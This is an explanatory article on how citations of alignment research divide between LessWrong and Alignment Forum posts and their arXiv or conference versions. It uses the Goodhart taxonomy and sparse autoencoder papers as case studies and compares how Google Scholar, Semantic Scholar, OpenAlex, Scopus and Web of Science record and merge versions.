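# How citations divide between alignment forum posts and their later arXiv or conference versions

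## From forum post to preprint to conference paper

Research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, is often published more than once. An author may first post a result on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, two linked websites, then post a rewritten version on the preprint server arXiv, and later present it at a machine learning conference such as NeurIPS or ICLR. Researchers who build on the result can cite any of these versions. Services that count citations, such as Google Scholar, may combine the citations, count them separately or miss some, so a paper's citation count can understate how many papers have used its research.

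A *work* is one piece of research, and each text that reports it is a *version*. A *forum post* is a text published on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum without formal peer review, in which other specialists judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it.

### The two forums

LessWrong is an online forum about human reasoning and decision-making where newcomers can post. According to its introductory page, *Welcome to LessWrong!*, the site grew out of the writings of AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and has hosted discussion of alignment for many years.

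The Alignment Forum is narrower and much harder to get into. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *AI Alignment Forum*, it replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, opening in beta on 10 July 2018 and officially on 29 October 2018. The LessWrong team runs the Alignment Forum and LessWrong on a shared database, and a post can appear on both. The forum's FAQ, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, put the membership at 50 to 100 people in 2021, by which time several hundred researchers had contributed about two thousand posts. Members can post without review and promote other people's LessWrong posts to the Alignment Forum. Everyone else has to wait for a decision, and a job in alignment research does not by itself earn membership.

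So there is a filter, but it differs from a journal's. Members can publish posts without refereeing, and readers vote and comment afterwards. In a launch statement that *AI Alignment Forum* reproduces, the founders wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested in a journal or a conference, but that an online forum promised faster and more comprehensive peer review. They offered no measurements to support this hope.

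### arXiv

arXiv is a free online archive of research papers. It began in the summer of 1991, when Joanne Cohn, a postdoctoral researcher in Princeton, was sending new string theory papers around by email and the list had grown cumbersome. Paul Ginsparg, then at Los Alamos, wrote scripts to automate the job by the next day, as arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, recalls in CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026). arXiv now serves eight fields, which Boboris (2026) lists on its blog: computer science is one of them, alongside physics, mathematics, economics and others. In 2026 it left Cornell University to become an independent non-profit.

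A paper on such a server is called a *preprint* because it usually appears before peer review or without it. Volunteer moderators check that each submission belongs to the subject and meets a basic scholarly standard, but they do not referee it. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that the moderator mostly glances at the title and abstract, that established authors usually pass, and that new authors get a closer look. A first-time author may also need an endorsement from someone who has already published there. Scientific American reported that papers typically appear within a day, whereas authors at traditional journals often wait half a year or more. Some forum authors have had more trouble with the moderators.

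### Review at NeurIPS and ICLR

In machine learning, conferences largely fill the role that journals have in other sciences. NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) are two of the largest, and they review papers in much the same way. Authors upload an anonymized paper with at most nine pages of main text to OpenReview, a website that hosts submissions and reviews. Anonymous reviewers write assessments, the authors reply, and a discussion follows. Area chairs, who each oversee a batch of submissions, then decide with more senior colleagues whether to accept the paper. The text published in the proceedings is the *conference version*.

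In its 2026 reviewer guide, ICLR asks reviewers to answer four questions: what problem the paper tackles, whether its approach is well motivated and well placed in the literature, whether the results support the claims, and how significant the work is. A forum post written for readers who already share its background may well have skipped the second question.

ICLR makes more of its review process public than NeurIPS does. It posts reviews during the discussion period, lets anyone with an account comment, and eventually makes every submission public under its authors' names, including rejected ones. NeurIPS (2026) publishes the reviews of accepted papers and lets authors decide whether to publish the reviews of rejected ones.

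Both conferences allow submissions that have already appeared online. ICLR's 2027 author guidelines allow papers that have appeared on websites without peer review, such as arXiv, or at workshops that publish no proceedings. This wording seems to cover forum posts too. NeurIPS accepts work already posted under its authors' names on arXiv, a personal website or social media, but warns that aggressive advertising during review may break its anonymity rules.

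### Why the post comes first

The usual order is post, preprint, sometimes a workshop paper, and conference paper, but many posts never get past the first stage. A workshop is a smaller meeting, often attached to a large conference, where authors can present work and still publish it elsewhere. Starting with a forum post is peculiar to alignment, but the middle steps are ordinary machine learning practice. ICLR's *A more open process*, a page about the conference's track for blog posts, calls releasing papers on arXiv before review "overwhelmingly common".

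Speed is the reason authors give most readily. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety non-profit Apollo Research, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields. The current ICLR calendar fits his estimate. Authors submitted by 16 September 2026, reviews came out on 29 October, and decisions are due on 9 December, twelve weeks after the deadline. But conference delays do little to explain why an author would skip arXiv, where the wait is about a day. The obstacle there is the work of writing a paper. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center told Transformer that people who expect human-level AI within two years may feel they cannot stand around writing papers. A commenter on *Publish or perish*, a 2023 post urging alignment researchers to write for academics, similarly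 argued that conference papers take time away from other things.

Authors are also drawn to the forums by the comments. Transformer describes the discussions on the two forums as detailed, quick and conducted in good faith, which it says is rare to the same degree in traditional venues. For some authors, the forum also already contains their whole intended audience. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual venues. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they did not know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy. Only the first answer is a reason to think a paper unnecessary, since a lack of know-how or time can also keep useful papers from being written.

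### How a reference becomes a citation

To count citations, we need to distinguish them from references, though the two words mean the same thing in everyday speech. A *reference* is an entry in a paper's bibliography. A *citation database*, such as Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Scopus or Web of Science, matches references to its records and counts them. A *record* is the database's entry for one text, or for a group of versions that it treats as one. A *citation* is a reference that a database has matched to the record of the text it names. *Bibliometrics* measures research by counting publications and citations, so it leaves out references that no database has matched.

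Take an invented entry from the bibliography of an invented conference paper:

> Okafor, R. (2023). Reward models forget rare instructions. Alignment Forum. Accessed 4 May 2024.

A person can read this line and find the post in seconds, but a database relies on software. The software extracts the line from the paper, splits it into author, title, year and place of publication, and searches for a record with the same details. If the database has a record for Okafor's post, the post's citation count goes up by one. Otherwise, the citation isn't counted.

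Suppose Okafor has since put a paper on arXiv under the same title as the post. The software may attach a reference to the post to the paper's record, which raises the paper's citation count. If Okafor had renamed the paper "Instruction Forgetting in Learned Reward Functions", that match would probably fail. Databases vary a good deal in how they handle such cases.

Real entries can be less helpful than Okafor's. The bibliography of *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) lists "Alignment Forum" as the author of a 2022 post on outer and inner misalignment, so software that relies on names would have no person to credit. At the start of 2023, the LessWrong post *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum* complained that academic authors had no easy support for citing either site. One commenter replied that ready-made bibliography entries would be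 much less useful unless Google Scholar also indexed the posts.

### Citation splitting

*Citation splitting* occurs when references to one work are spread over two or more versions, so no single version's citation count includes them all. Suppose 100 papers use a result that appeared first as a forum post and then as a paper. Of these, 12 cite only the post, 80 cite only the paper, and 8 cite both.

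| What someone counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Citations of the paper | 80 + 8 | 88 |
| Citations of the post | 12 + 8 | 20 |
| The two counts added together | 88 + 20 | 108 |
| Papers that cite either version | 12 + 80 + 8 | 100 |

Counting only citations to the paper gives 88 and leaves out the 12 papers that cite only the forum post. Adding the post's 20 citations gives 108, which counts eight papers twice because they cite both versions. Subtracting this overlap gives the correct total, 88 + 20 − 8 = 100. Finding the overlap requires the lists of citing papers. From the two totals alone, the true number could be anywhere from 88, if every paper that cites the post also cites the paper, to 108, if no paper cites both.

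A database can solve the problem by *merging* the records of several versions so that they share one citation count. A merged record that counted each citing paper once would show 100. But if the database has no record for the post, it can't count the 12 papers. The paper's 88 citations can also be split. If 50 of the citing papers cite the arXiv preprint and 38 cite the conference version, and the database keeps the two versions separate, the highest count it shows is 50.

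### The case for republication

*Republication* means issuing a result from a forum post again as a preprint or conference paper, usually rewritten and extended. In August 2022, a LessWrong user writing as JanB argued for it in a post titled "Your posts should be on arXiv". JanB pointed out that arXiv papers appear in Google Scholar and reach more readers through newsletters and other tools that sift new arXiv papers. They also accumulate citations, which search results display. JanB expected a visible citation count to attract readers, some of whom would then cite the paper and raise the count further.

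JanB also saw two smaller benefits in posting a preprint. The first, which JanB was unsure about, is that a preprint firmly establishes whose contribution the result is. JanB worried that if people felt forum posts did not count, somebody could build a little on one and then claim the whole result. The second is that a preprint is easier to cite, because an arXiv paper lends more credibility than a forum post to the bibliography of a machine learning paper or to a Wikipedia article. JanB thought that a conference would bring still more readers and citations but take significantly more work, and that most LessWrong posts should not go on arXiv.

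Commenters on the post disagreed about how much arXiv helps. A former research consultant, who had prepared evidence summaries for government and industry, reported that anything outside Google Scholar and the publication repositories almost always got left out. Another commenter doubted that arXiv added much beyond status, since a web search on an AI safety topic already leads to the two forums, and a web page is easier to search and browse than a PDF. Both can be right, because they had different readers in mind, and the consultant's clients were never going to browse LessWrong.

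Since 2022, arXiv's computer science section has stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference has already peer-reviewed and accepted them, The Decoder reported. Several of the texts JanB wanted to see on arXiv were long conceptual reports, and moderators might well treat some of them as review articles or position papers. The advice still largely applies to experimental work.

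JanB gave two kinds of reasons but no citation counts, and counts could not be used to distinguish between them. In the invented case, the 80 papers that cite only the paper may come from researchers who would never have come across the post, in which case republication brought the result new users. Or they may come from people who had read the post but preferred to cite something more respectable, in which case republication changed the bibliographies but not how the result was used. The database shows 88 either way. The number would also be high if authors tend to republish their best posts, which might have done well in any form.

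Two questions remain. How do citations of alignment research divide between forum posts and the papers that follow them? And does republication make forum work count in machine learning bibliometrics, or does it mostly make visible, under another title, influence the work already had?

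## When a post and a paper are the same work

It makes sense to combine the citations of a post and a paper when both report the same result. This was a given in the invented example of the 100 papers, but with real texts somebody has to establish it first. If the paper is new research that merely started from the post, the two citation counts should be kept separate.

Four tests help to decide:

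- Shared authors: the same people, or some of them, wrote both texts.
- Shared central claim: both texts argue for the same main conclusion.
- Shared evidence: both rest on the same experiments, proofs or examples.
- A statement of origin: the authors write that one text is the basis of the other.

An ordinary preprint and its journal article easily count as the same work. Klein, Broadwell and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-print Versions*, matched about 12,000 journal articles to their arXiv preprints and found that the text generally changed very little. In around 90% of cases, the two titles differed in length by a tenth or less. Some of this similarity may arise because authors updated their preprints after acceptance, since the main comparison used the latest version on arXiv. Forum posts can change much more before they become papers,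 and the tests for whether the two are the same work may then give different answers.

### Garrabrant's Goodhart taxonomy

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people steer by it. On 30 December 2017, half a year before the Alignment Forum opened, Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *Goodhart Taxonomy* on LessWrong. Garrabrant proposed that at least four different mechanisms lie behind the law. In the post's notation, V is the true goal and U is the proxy, the measure that someone optimizes in its place. Most of the illustrations come from basketball:

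- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus noise, U = V + X, so choosing the largest U tends to select a large X as well. Height helps in basketball, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player.
- Extremal: a correlation seen at ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: the proxy and the goal are correlated, but changing the proxy does not change the goal. Taking up basketball won't make anyone taller.
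- Adversarial: people with other goals game the proxy. Aspiring professionals might lie about their height.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) put *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* on arXiv on 13 March 2018, within three months of the post, and revised it three times, the last time in February 2019. They kept the post's four mechanisms, divided some of them into subtypes, including three kinds of causal failure, and added causal diagrams. They left out the post's sections on mitigation, where Garrabrant suggested, for example, that an employer might keep its performance measures secret from employees. Researchers therefore have to cite the paper for the diagrams and the post for the advice on mitigation.

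The two authors describe the change from post to paper differently. In MIRI's *New paper* (2018), a blog post announcing the preprint, Garrabrant wrote that David Manheim had "helped write up my taxonomy as a paper" with more detail on the mechanisms, which sounds like a change of format. Manheim has recalled doing more, including extending the text to cover points on which he disagreed with the post. The two had also discussed Goodhart's law a good deal beforehand, and Manheim had written about it elsewhere. The post's single byline therefore does not reflect all of the thinking behind the paper.

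Manheim was more specific in a reply to *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a later LessWrong post. Its author objected that the adversarial category was too broad and that regressional cases hardly belonged under Goodhart's law. Manheim answered that the paper had clarified the sub-cases of extremal and causal failure, and had drawn a clearer connection to an observation already familiar on LessWrong, that two correlated quantities diverge at their extremes. He conceded that the adversarial category had still needed work, which he later attempted in a separate paper on failures involving several agents.

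By these tests, the paper is on balance a much extended version of the post. Garrabrant wrote the post and co-wrote the paper with Manheim, and the paper's abstract says it expands on Garrabrant's earlier discussion. Shared evidence is hard to judge because neither text reports an experiment, and the paper's diagrams are at least partly new support for the argument. But both texts make the same central claim, that Goodhart's law covers these four mechanisms. Manheim's additions changed the detail within the categories but not the categories themselves.

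### From the interim report to the sparse autoencoder paper

Sparse autoencoders are a tool for working out what a neural network represents. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, *superposition*, is that the model represents more features than it has neurons, by giving each feature a direction that runs across many neurons. An autoencoder is a second network that learns a list of such directions and rebuilds the model's internal activity from them. Its training minimizes

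‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

where x is the recorded activity, x̂ is the reconstruction, and c lists how strongly each learned feature is active. The second term penalizes activity in c, so that only a few features are active at once, and α sets the strength of the penalty.

*Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* tested whether this simple method could find the right features. Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge wrote it while working at Conjecture, an AI safety company. They tagged the post as an interim research report, and a weekly digest of forum posts listed it for 12–18 December 2022. They generated artificial activity from features they had defined themselves, twice as many as there were dimensions, and the autoencoder recovered them. On activity from a small language model, the results looked so different that they couldn't tell whether the autoencoder had found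 the real features. They published anyway so that others could start building on the finding.

Nine months later, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) reported results on two open language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 describe what a learned feature responded to, then measured how well the description predicted the feature's activity on other text. Their features scored higher on average than individual dimensions of the model's activity, random directions and the output of two standard statistical methods, although the advantage nearly disappeared in the final layer. They also edited features to change how the model completed a sentence, and needed fewer edits than with one of the standard methods. When they replaced one layer's activity in Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's imperfect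 reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

This paper has three versions of its own, and the names on them vary:

| Text | Date | Authors in order |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, Alignment Forum | December 2022 | Sharkey, Braun, Millidge |
| Preprint, arXiv | 15 September 2023 | Cunningham, Ewart, Riggs, Huben, Sharkey |
| Workshop paper, NeurIPS | 2023 | Cunningham, Ewart, Smith, Huben, Sharkey |
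| Conference version, ICLR | 2024 | Huben, Cunningham, Smith, Ewart, Sharkey |

The arXiv preprint by Cunningham and colleagues and the conference version by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) are the same work. They share a title, an abstract and five authors, one of whom appears as Logan Riggs in the preprint and Logan Smith in the conference version. Because one reference begins with Cunningham and the other with Huben, a reader who knows the work only by its first author could take them for two papers. The workshop version still lists Cunningham first but already uses the name Smith.

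It is less obvious whether the paper is also a version of the interim report, but there are some reasons to think so. Sharkey wrote the interim report with two colleagues and later supervised the paper. The basic method is the same, and the heading of the paper's method section repeats most of the interim report's title. The Conjecture team had also written that any final report would come with code, and the paper did.

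The post and the paper fail the other tests for being the same work. Braun and Millidge are not among the paper's authors, and four of its five authors did not write the post. The post's main claim is that the method recovers known features from artificial data, while the paper's is that the method finds interpretable features in real language models, a claim based on new models and new measurements. Cunningham and colleagues cite the post as they would cite anyone else's result, as empirical support for the idea that a sparsity penalty can recover the true features.

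They also write that they were "building on" the post and that it motivated their work. Manheim and Garrabrant used nearly the same wording for a paper with the same central claim as its post, so such a statement alone cannot establish whether a post and a paper are the same work.

The posts published between the two texts make it even less likely that the second is a simple revision of the first. In April 2023 the original team shared slides in *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report* and explained that they had had little time for the project. In June other researchers published a replication, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, for which they wrote new code because the original was proprietary. They planned to move on to larger models and automated tests of interpretability. In July, *Autointerpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* reported such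 tests for two parts of Pythia-70M. Its writer thanks four of the paper's five authors for their work on the project, so the writer was presumably the fifth, Cunningham. The September paper seems to have grown out of this replication project.

In a later review of the interim report, Sharkey wrote that "two parallel works" had used its method or a slight modification of it. Cunningham and colleagues wrote one, and the AI company Anthropic wrote the other. Using the method isn't enough to make a paper a version of the report, because Anthropic's paper would then be one too, which nobody would accept. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues is a successor to the interim report rather than a version of it.

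### Three relations, and when to add the counts

A *version* makes the same central claim as the earlier text, even if the wording, some authors and much of the detail have changed. The Goodhart paper is a version of Garrabrant's post, and the ICLR paper is a version of the arXiv preprint. The citations to each pair should be combined, provided that a paper citing both texts counts once.

Authors may also build a larger study around one of their own earlier results. The July 2023 post on automated interpretation led to this kind of *extension by the same authors*. The September paper extends the post's finding to every layer of Pythia-70M and adds new experiments. A combined citation count is defensible as a total for the whole line of research, if it is labeled that way. But it would overstate how often people use the original finding, because some papers will have cited the September paper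 only for its editing experiment.

In the remaining case, *a later paper by others* formalises or develops the idea, as when other researchers refined the logit lens, a technique from a LessWrong post, into the tuned lens. Anthropic's paper is related to the interim report in this way. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues mostly is too, although Sharkey contributed to both, which makes it a borderline case. Adding the counts is not justified here because it would credit the post with experiments that other people designed and ran. There would also be no obvious place to stop, since other papers build on the later paper in turn. The later paper's reference to the post already counts as one citation. The post may well have had more influence than its own count shows, but finding out would require reading the citing papers to see what they took from it.

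Whether a paper is a version of a post or an extension of it is partly a matter of judgement. Someone who gave more weight to Manheim's subtypes and diagrams could call the Goodhart paper an extension, and would then report a combined count only as a total for the taxonomy and its later development. Publishing the separate counts next to any combined one lets readers classify the paper differently.

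### Matching papers whose titles have changed

Reading texts side by side works for a handful of cases, but large studies have to rely on titles and names. In *How many preprints have actually been printed and why*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) looked for the published versions of 141,961 computer science preprints first posted on arXiv between 2008 and 2017.

Lin and colleagues looked for published versions of the preprints in three steps. For 28.7% of the preprints, arXiv's records listed the published version or the place of publication. For the rest, they searched Crossref and DBLP, two large catalogues of scholarly publications, for a text with the same title that included the preprint's first author among its authors. This search matched another 37.0%. Some of the remaining preprints had been published under new titles, so they trained a classifier to find these, which added 11.4%.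 They found no published version for the remaining preprints, nearly a quarter of the total.

The classifier uses a language model trained on scientific text to compare two titles and estimate the probability that they belong to the same paper. It accepts a match if the probability is above one half and the preprint's first author is also listed as an author on the other text. The matching training examples came from arXiv preprints whose titles changed between versions. One paper on rectal cancer scans had four successive titles, which gave six matching pairs. For non-matching examples, the team paired preprints with search results that shared no authors with them.

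The classifier was right on 78% of the test data, against 50% for an older method that looks for similar wording. But none of the non-matches the team chose share an author, which makes the test easier and leaves out the hardest case, separate works by the same author. The author check alone should reject every non-match, so nearly all the errors should be true matches that the classifier missed. Its F1 score, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, was 0.72. Both scores fit a test set in which half the pairs are true matches and the classifier finds about 56% of them. If it did no better on the real preprints, the 11.4% figure for retitled papers is too low.

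The classifier may also have made errors in the other direction. It never had to tell apart two different papers by the same author, which it would need to do to distinguish a version from an extension. Some of its roughly 16,000 matches could be follow-up papers, and the test results aren't enough to estimate how many.

Forum posts are harder to match at every step. arXiv has a field for where a preprint was later published, but none for an earlier forum post, so the link depends on the authors mentioning it, as Manheim and Garrabrant did in their abstract. A plain title search would not connect their paper, "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law", to the post "Goodhart Taxonomy", because the titles share little besides Goodhart's name. Matching by author can also fail because many people post on LessWrong under usernames, as JanB did, and a username won't match the name on a paper.

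Passing the author check is also weak evidence that a post and a paper are the same work. Sharkey is first author on the interim report and also an author on the September paper, and both titles are about sparse autoencoders and features. A classifier like the one Lin and colleagues built could easily match the two and count the paper as a version of the report, when it is a successor. The classifier's rule also compares only two texts at a time, which is a problem when several posts lead to one paper.

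Finding all the references to a single post takes some care, because citations can differ in the title, date or site name they give. Cunningham and colleagues date the interim report to 2023 and drop the tag "Interim Research Report" from its title. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3*, a research post from an interpretability company, makes the tag the first words of the title. Manheim and Garrabrant cite *Goodhart Taxonomy* as a page on "Lesserwrong", from the web address LessWrong was using at the time.

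## How citation databases record posts, preprints and conference papers

A citation database counts a reference with a variant title, date or site name only if its software can parse the reference and the database has a record to match it to. Databases differ in which references they can parse, which works they have records for, and whether they combine the citation counts of a preprint and its conference version.

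### How software reads a bibliography

Kinney, Anastasiades and colleagues (2023), in *The Semantic Scholar Open Data Platform*, describe the process for Semantic Scholar, a free search engine that the Allen Institute for AI launched in 2015. In January 2023 it held about 205 million papers and 2.4 billion citations, far too many for people to match by hand. The software works in five steps:

1. It collects papers from more than 50 sources, including arXiv, publishers, its own web crawler and Crossref.
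2. It turns each PDF into plain text. A PDF stores instructions for placing characters on a page, so the software has to infer where words begin and in what order they run.
3. It finds the bibliography. One model looks at an image of the page and marks regions such as figures and tables, and another labels stretches of text as title, author, body text or bibliography entry.
4. It splits each bibliography entry into its parts, such as author and title.
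5. It compares the title and authors in the entry with those in its records, allowing for small differences, and links the two papers if they are similar enough.

Kinney and colleagues call the extraction from PDFs "difficult and subject to errors". If it fails for an entry, the reference is not recorded as a citation. The same happens if an author links to a forum post in the running text but leaves it out of the bibliography, because the software has no entry to match. Google Scholar's *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* also ask for a section with a standard heading such as "References", where each entry is a formal citation without free-form commentary.

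Semantic Scholar groups versions of a paper in a separate step. Its software first sorts papers into blocks with similar titles. A trained model then scores every pair of papers within a block on how closely their titles, abstracts, authors and venues agree. Kinney and colleagues note that authors sometimes release a new version under an almost completely different title. This happened with the arXiv paper on activation addition, a technique for steering language models. The software may put two such versions in different blocks, and the model then never compares them.

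The model's training could also have taught it to keep a preprint separate from its conference version. As examples of duplicates, the team used pairs with the same PDF or the same DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that many publishers and archives register for each text. As examples of separate papers, it used pairs with similar titles but different DOIs or PDFs, and a preprint and its conference version could easily fall into this group. Authors can fix some of the mistakes by claiming their author page and editing the list of papers, and staff handle corrections by email.

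A matching error removes the citation from the counts, whereas a grouping error keeps it but may leave it on a record that nobody looks at.

### Google Scholar

According to its *Publisher Support* page, Google Scholar tries to group a work's preprint, conference paper and journal article so that it can "collect all citations to all versions of a work". It does this partly because citation counts affect how it ranks search results. If it can read the publisher's full text, it displays that as the primary version.

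It is less clear whether a forum post can join such a group. Scholar's guidelines for webmasters require a site to consist mainly of scholarly articles, such as journal and conference papers, technical reports, dissertations and preprints. LessWrong probably fails this test because it also hosts a lot of writing that isn't scholarly. The Alignment Forum is more likely to pass. An author who doesn't want to depend on either site can put a PDF of the post on a personal website. The PDF should have the title in large type, the authors' names below it and a list of references at the end. According to the guidelines, Scholar should normally find such a file within several weeks.

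A post can also get a record without being indexed. Google Scholar labels some search results "[citation]" and gives them no link. Its *Search Help* explains that other scholarly articles refer to these texts but Scholar has not found them online. A forum post can have this label even though it is publicly available online. If enough of Okafor's readers cite the post, it could have a citation-only record with its own count.

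Searchers can hide these citation-only records by unchecking a box. Anne-Wil Harzing develops the citation analysis program Publish or Perish, which is unrelated to the 2023 forum post of the same name. The program has a button that removes every citation-only record from the results. Harzing (2022) explains in *Google Scholar: Stray citations* that most of the stray records produced by misspelled names and titles are citation-only, so an analyst has a good reason to press the button. But some citation-only records are for real works, including two of Harzing's own more highly cited ones, a monograph and the program itself. An analyst who cleaned up data on alignment research this way would delete the forum posts along with the misspelled records.

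Authors can fix some of this in their Google Scholar profiles. According to Google Scholar's help page on profiles, an author can add a missing text by hand, wait a few days for its citations to appear, then select it together with another version and click "Merge". Okafor could add the post this way and merge it with the paper. If Google Scholar automatically identifies two entries in a profile as the same article, it crosses out one count and includes the citations only once in the author's totals. An asterisk next to a count means that some of the citations may belong to another text.

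Merging by hand depends on authors having a profile and maintaining it. Google Scholar adds new papers several times a week, but corrections to existing records outside the profile usually take six to nine months and sometimes more than a year.

### OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar

OpenAlex is an open catalogue of more than 320 million scholarly works, and its records come closest to distinguishing works from their versions. OpenAlex's *Works Overview* calls each copy of a text a location. A preprint on arXiv, the published article and a manuscript in a university repository are three locations, which OpenAlex tries to group as one work. If two copies share an identifier, such as a DOI or an arXiv number, OpenAlex treats them as the same work. Otherwise, software compares their titles and authors. If a copy matches nothing, OpenAlex records it as a new work.

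A work may have one DOI for the preprint and another for the published version. OpenAlex displays only the published one, so someone who checks only that field could conclude that the preprint is missing. According to OpenAlex's *FAQ*, when OpenAlex later finds that two works are duplicates, it merges them and redirects the old identifier to the surviving record. It misses some duplicates. In March 2026 a user, Elisabeth Shook, reported in *Dataset Versions Not Connected?* that OpenAlex had separate records for versions of the same dataset, with different citation counts and no metadata connecting them. The same can happen to any work, including a paper, whose versions have different identifiers and fail the title comparison.

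OpenAlex defines a work as "any scholarly document", which is broad enough to include a forum post. To be recorded, though, a post has to appear in one of OpenAlex's sources, which include university repositories and the DOI registries Crossref and DataCite. A post with a DOI from either registry could plausibly get a record.

Whether Semantic Scholar includes forum posts is harder to judge. Kinney and colleagues list a web crawler among its sources but give no rule for forums, and the software that processes papers works on PDFs. Semantic Scholar is therefore very likely to include an arXiv preprint but unlikely to include a post that exists only as a web page.

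### Scopus and Web of Science

Scopus and Web of Science are subscription databases that index selected journals and conference proceedings, and universities often use them to evaluate research. Neither indexes forum posts. Both have added preprints but keep them separate from published papers.

*What are preprints?*, a Scopus help page last updated in August 2024, describes a preprint and its published article as separate and living "in parallel". At that time Scopus did not record citations to or from preprints, link preprints to their published articles, or count them in any metrics. It also included a preprint only if its author already had peer-reviewed publications in Scopus. If a forum author with no such publications had followed JanB's advice and posted on arXiv, Scopus would not have included the preprint.

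A library guide from Imperial College London says that Scopus has a separate tab for "secondary documents", which are texts it doesn't index but has found in the references of indexed papers. A forum post could appear there, but an ordinary search shows only the main documents.

Clarivate added a Preprint Citation Index to Web of Science in February 2023, with nearly two million preprints from arXiv and four other servers. Clarivate's *The Preprint Citation Index* describes it as a standalone database, separate from the Core Collection, the selected literature Clarivate uses to calculate its metrics. A search of all databases leaves out preprints unless the user asks for them. Preprints are supposed to be linked to their published articles, but a librarian at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology found the links "often times incomplete", according to the university library's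 *New Database*.

Clarivate's rule also covers citations *from* preprints. When a preprint cites an article in the Core Collection, Web of Science links to the preprint but does not add it to the article's "Times Cited" count. This matters in computer science, where Lin and colleagues found no published version for nearly a quarter of the arXiv preprints they studied. If such a preprint cites an alignment paper, the paper's "Times Cited" count stays the same, even if the reference correctly names the conference version.

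Web of Science's "Cited Reference" search covers bibliography entries even when the cited text has no full record, so a researcher could look for forum posts there, though it might take patience. In Harzing's example, Geert Hofstede's book *Culture's Consequences* had more than 100 stray records there, beyond the main ones for its two editions. Some came from page numbers or wrong years, and others from misspellings such as "CULTURES OCNSEQUENCE", which Web of Science's own staff seem to have typed. Google Scholar had fewer than 30 variants.

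The rules of the five databases compare as follows:

| Database | Can a forum post have a record? | Do preprint and conference version share a count? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Scholar | Yes, at least a citation-only record | Yes, if it groups them |
| Semantic Scholar | No stated rule, but unlikely without a PDF | Yes, if it recognises them as duplicates |
| OpenAlex | Possibly, especially with a DOI | Yes, if it matches them |
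| Scopus | Only as a secondary document | No |
| Web of Science | Only as an entry in the cited reference search | No |

### Shadow citations and count ranges

When a preprint and its published version have separate records, anyone who looks only at the published version will miss references to the preprint. *The case for citation count ranges* (2026), a July post on the blog Leiden Madtrics, calls these shadow citations. Some preprints have hundreds. According to the post, Scopus and Web of Science both display separate citation counts for the preprint and the published article, with no straightforward way to see the combined number. The Scopus help page, however, says that Scopus does not capture citations to preprints at all. Scopus may have changed its practice in the two years between the help page and the post. In both accounts, the published paper's count leaves out references to the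 preprint.

Counting versions separately penalizes authors who post free copies of their work. Suppose two conference papers each have 90 citing papers. If one was never posted as a preprint, all 90 references name the conference version. If 50 of the papers citing the other name its arXiv version, its main record shows 40 citations. The second paper looks less than half as influential, although just as many papers cite it.

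The post proposes that databases display a range instead of a single number. A range could express doubt about matching, with strict rules at the low end and tolerant ones at the high end. It could also express different definitions of what people are citing, from one particular version to the whole family. To illustrate both, the post's author searched the Web of Science Core Collection in June 2026 for references to Carl von Clausewitz's *Vom Kriege* (*On War*), first published in 1832:

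| What counts as a match | Citing works |
|---|---|
| Original edition, with author, title and year exactly right | 43 |
| Original edition, with some errors in author or title | 66 |
| Any edition or translation, with an accurate name and title | 689 |
| Any entry that recognisably refers to Clausewitz and the book | 1,487 |

Tolerating errors raises the count for the original edition from 43 to 66. Including other editions and translations, without tolerating errors, raises it from 43 to 689. Doing both more than doubles the 689.

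*On War* is an extreme case, with almost two centuries of editions and translations. An alignment paper with three or four versions in one language should have a much narrower range. But ranges could help forum authors by including citations to their forum posts, a use the post proposing ranges does not discuss. In the invented case of the 100 papers, the range would run from 88 for the paper alone to 100 for the paper and its forum post. To reach 100, the database would have to recognise the forum post as part of the family, and Scopus and Web of Science give posts no ordinary record to add. The post proposing ranges also suggests showing users the exact text of each matched reference and whether it counts toward the low or the high figure. Even without ranges, this would let anyone check whether a reference was to the forum post or the paper.

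### Metadata, DOIs and a citation button for the forums

Forums could easily remove some of the obstacles to having their posts indexed. In the 2023 LessWrong discussion of citability, the original poster pointed to MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, which gives readers a ready-made bibliography entry for each question. The forums could easily have copied this feature. Getting Google Scholar to index posts seemed harder until the writer behind gwern.net, a personal website of long essays, explained how that site had come to be indexed.

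The method consists of a few tags in the code of each page, which readers don't see. The writer had copied them from the websites of the physicist Michael Nielsen, which were already showing up in Google Scholar, and wasn't sure which ones were necessary. Google Scholar's guidelines settle most of that question. A page needs three pieces of information:

- `citation_title`: the title of the text
- `citation_author`: the full name of at least the first author
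- `citation_publication_date`: the date, or at least the year, of publication

If any of the three is missing, Scholar treats the page as if it had no tags. The other tags on gwern.net include some for Twitter and link previews, which aren't part of any tag scheme the guidelines list. Gwern.net is one writer's collection of essays rather than a journal, so its success also suggests that Google Scholar applies its rule about scholarly content loosely.

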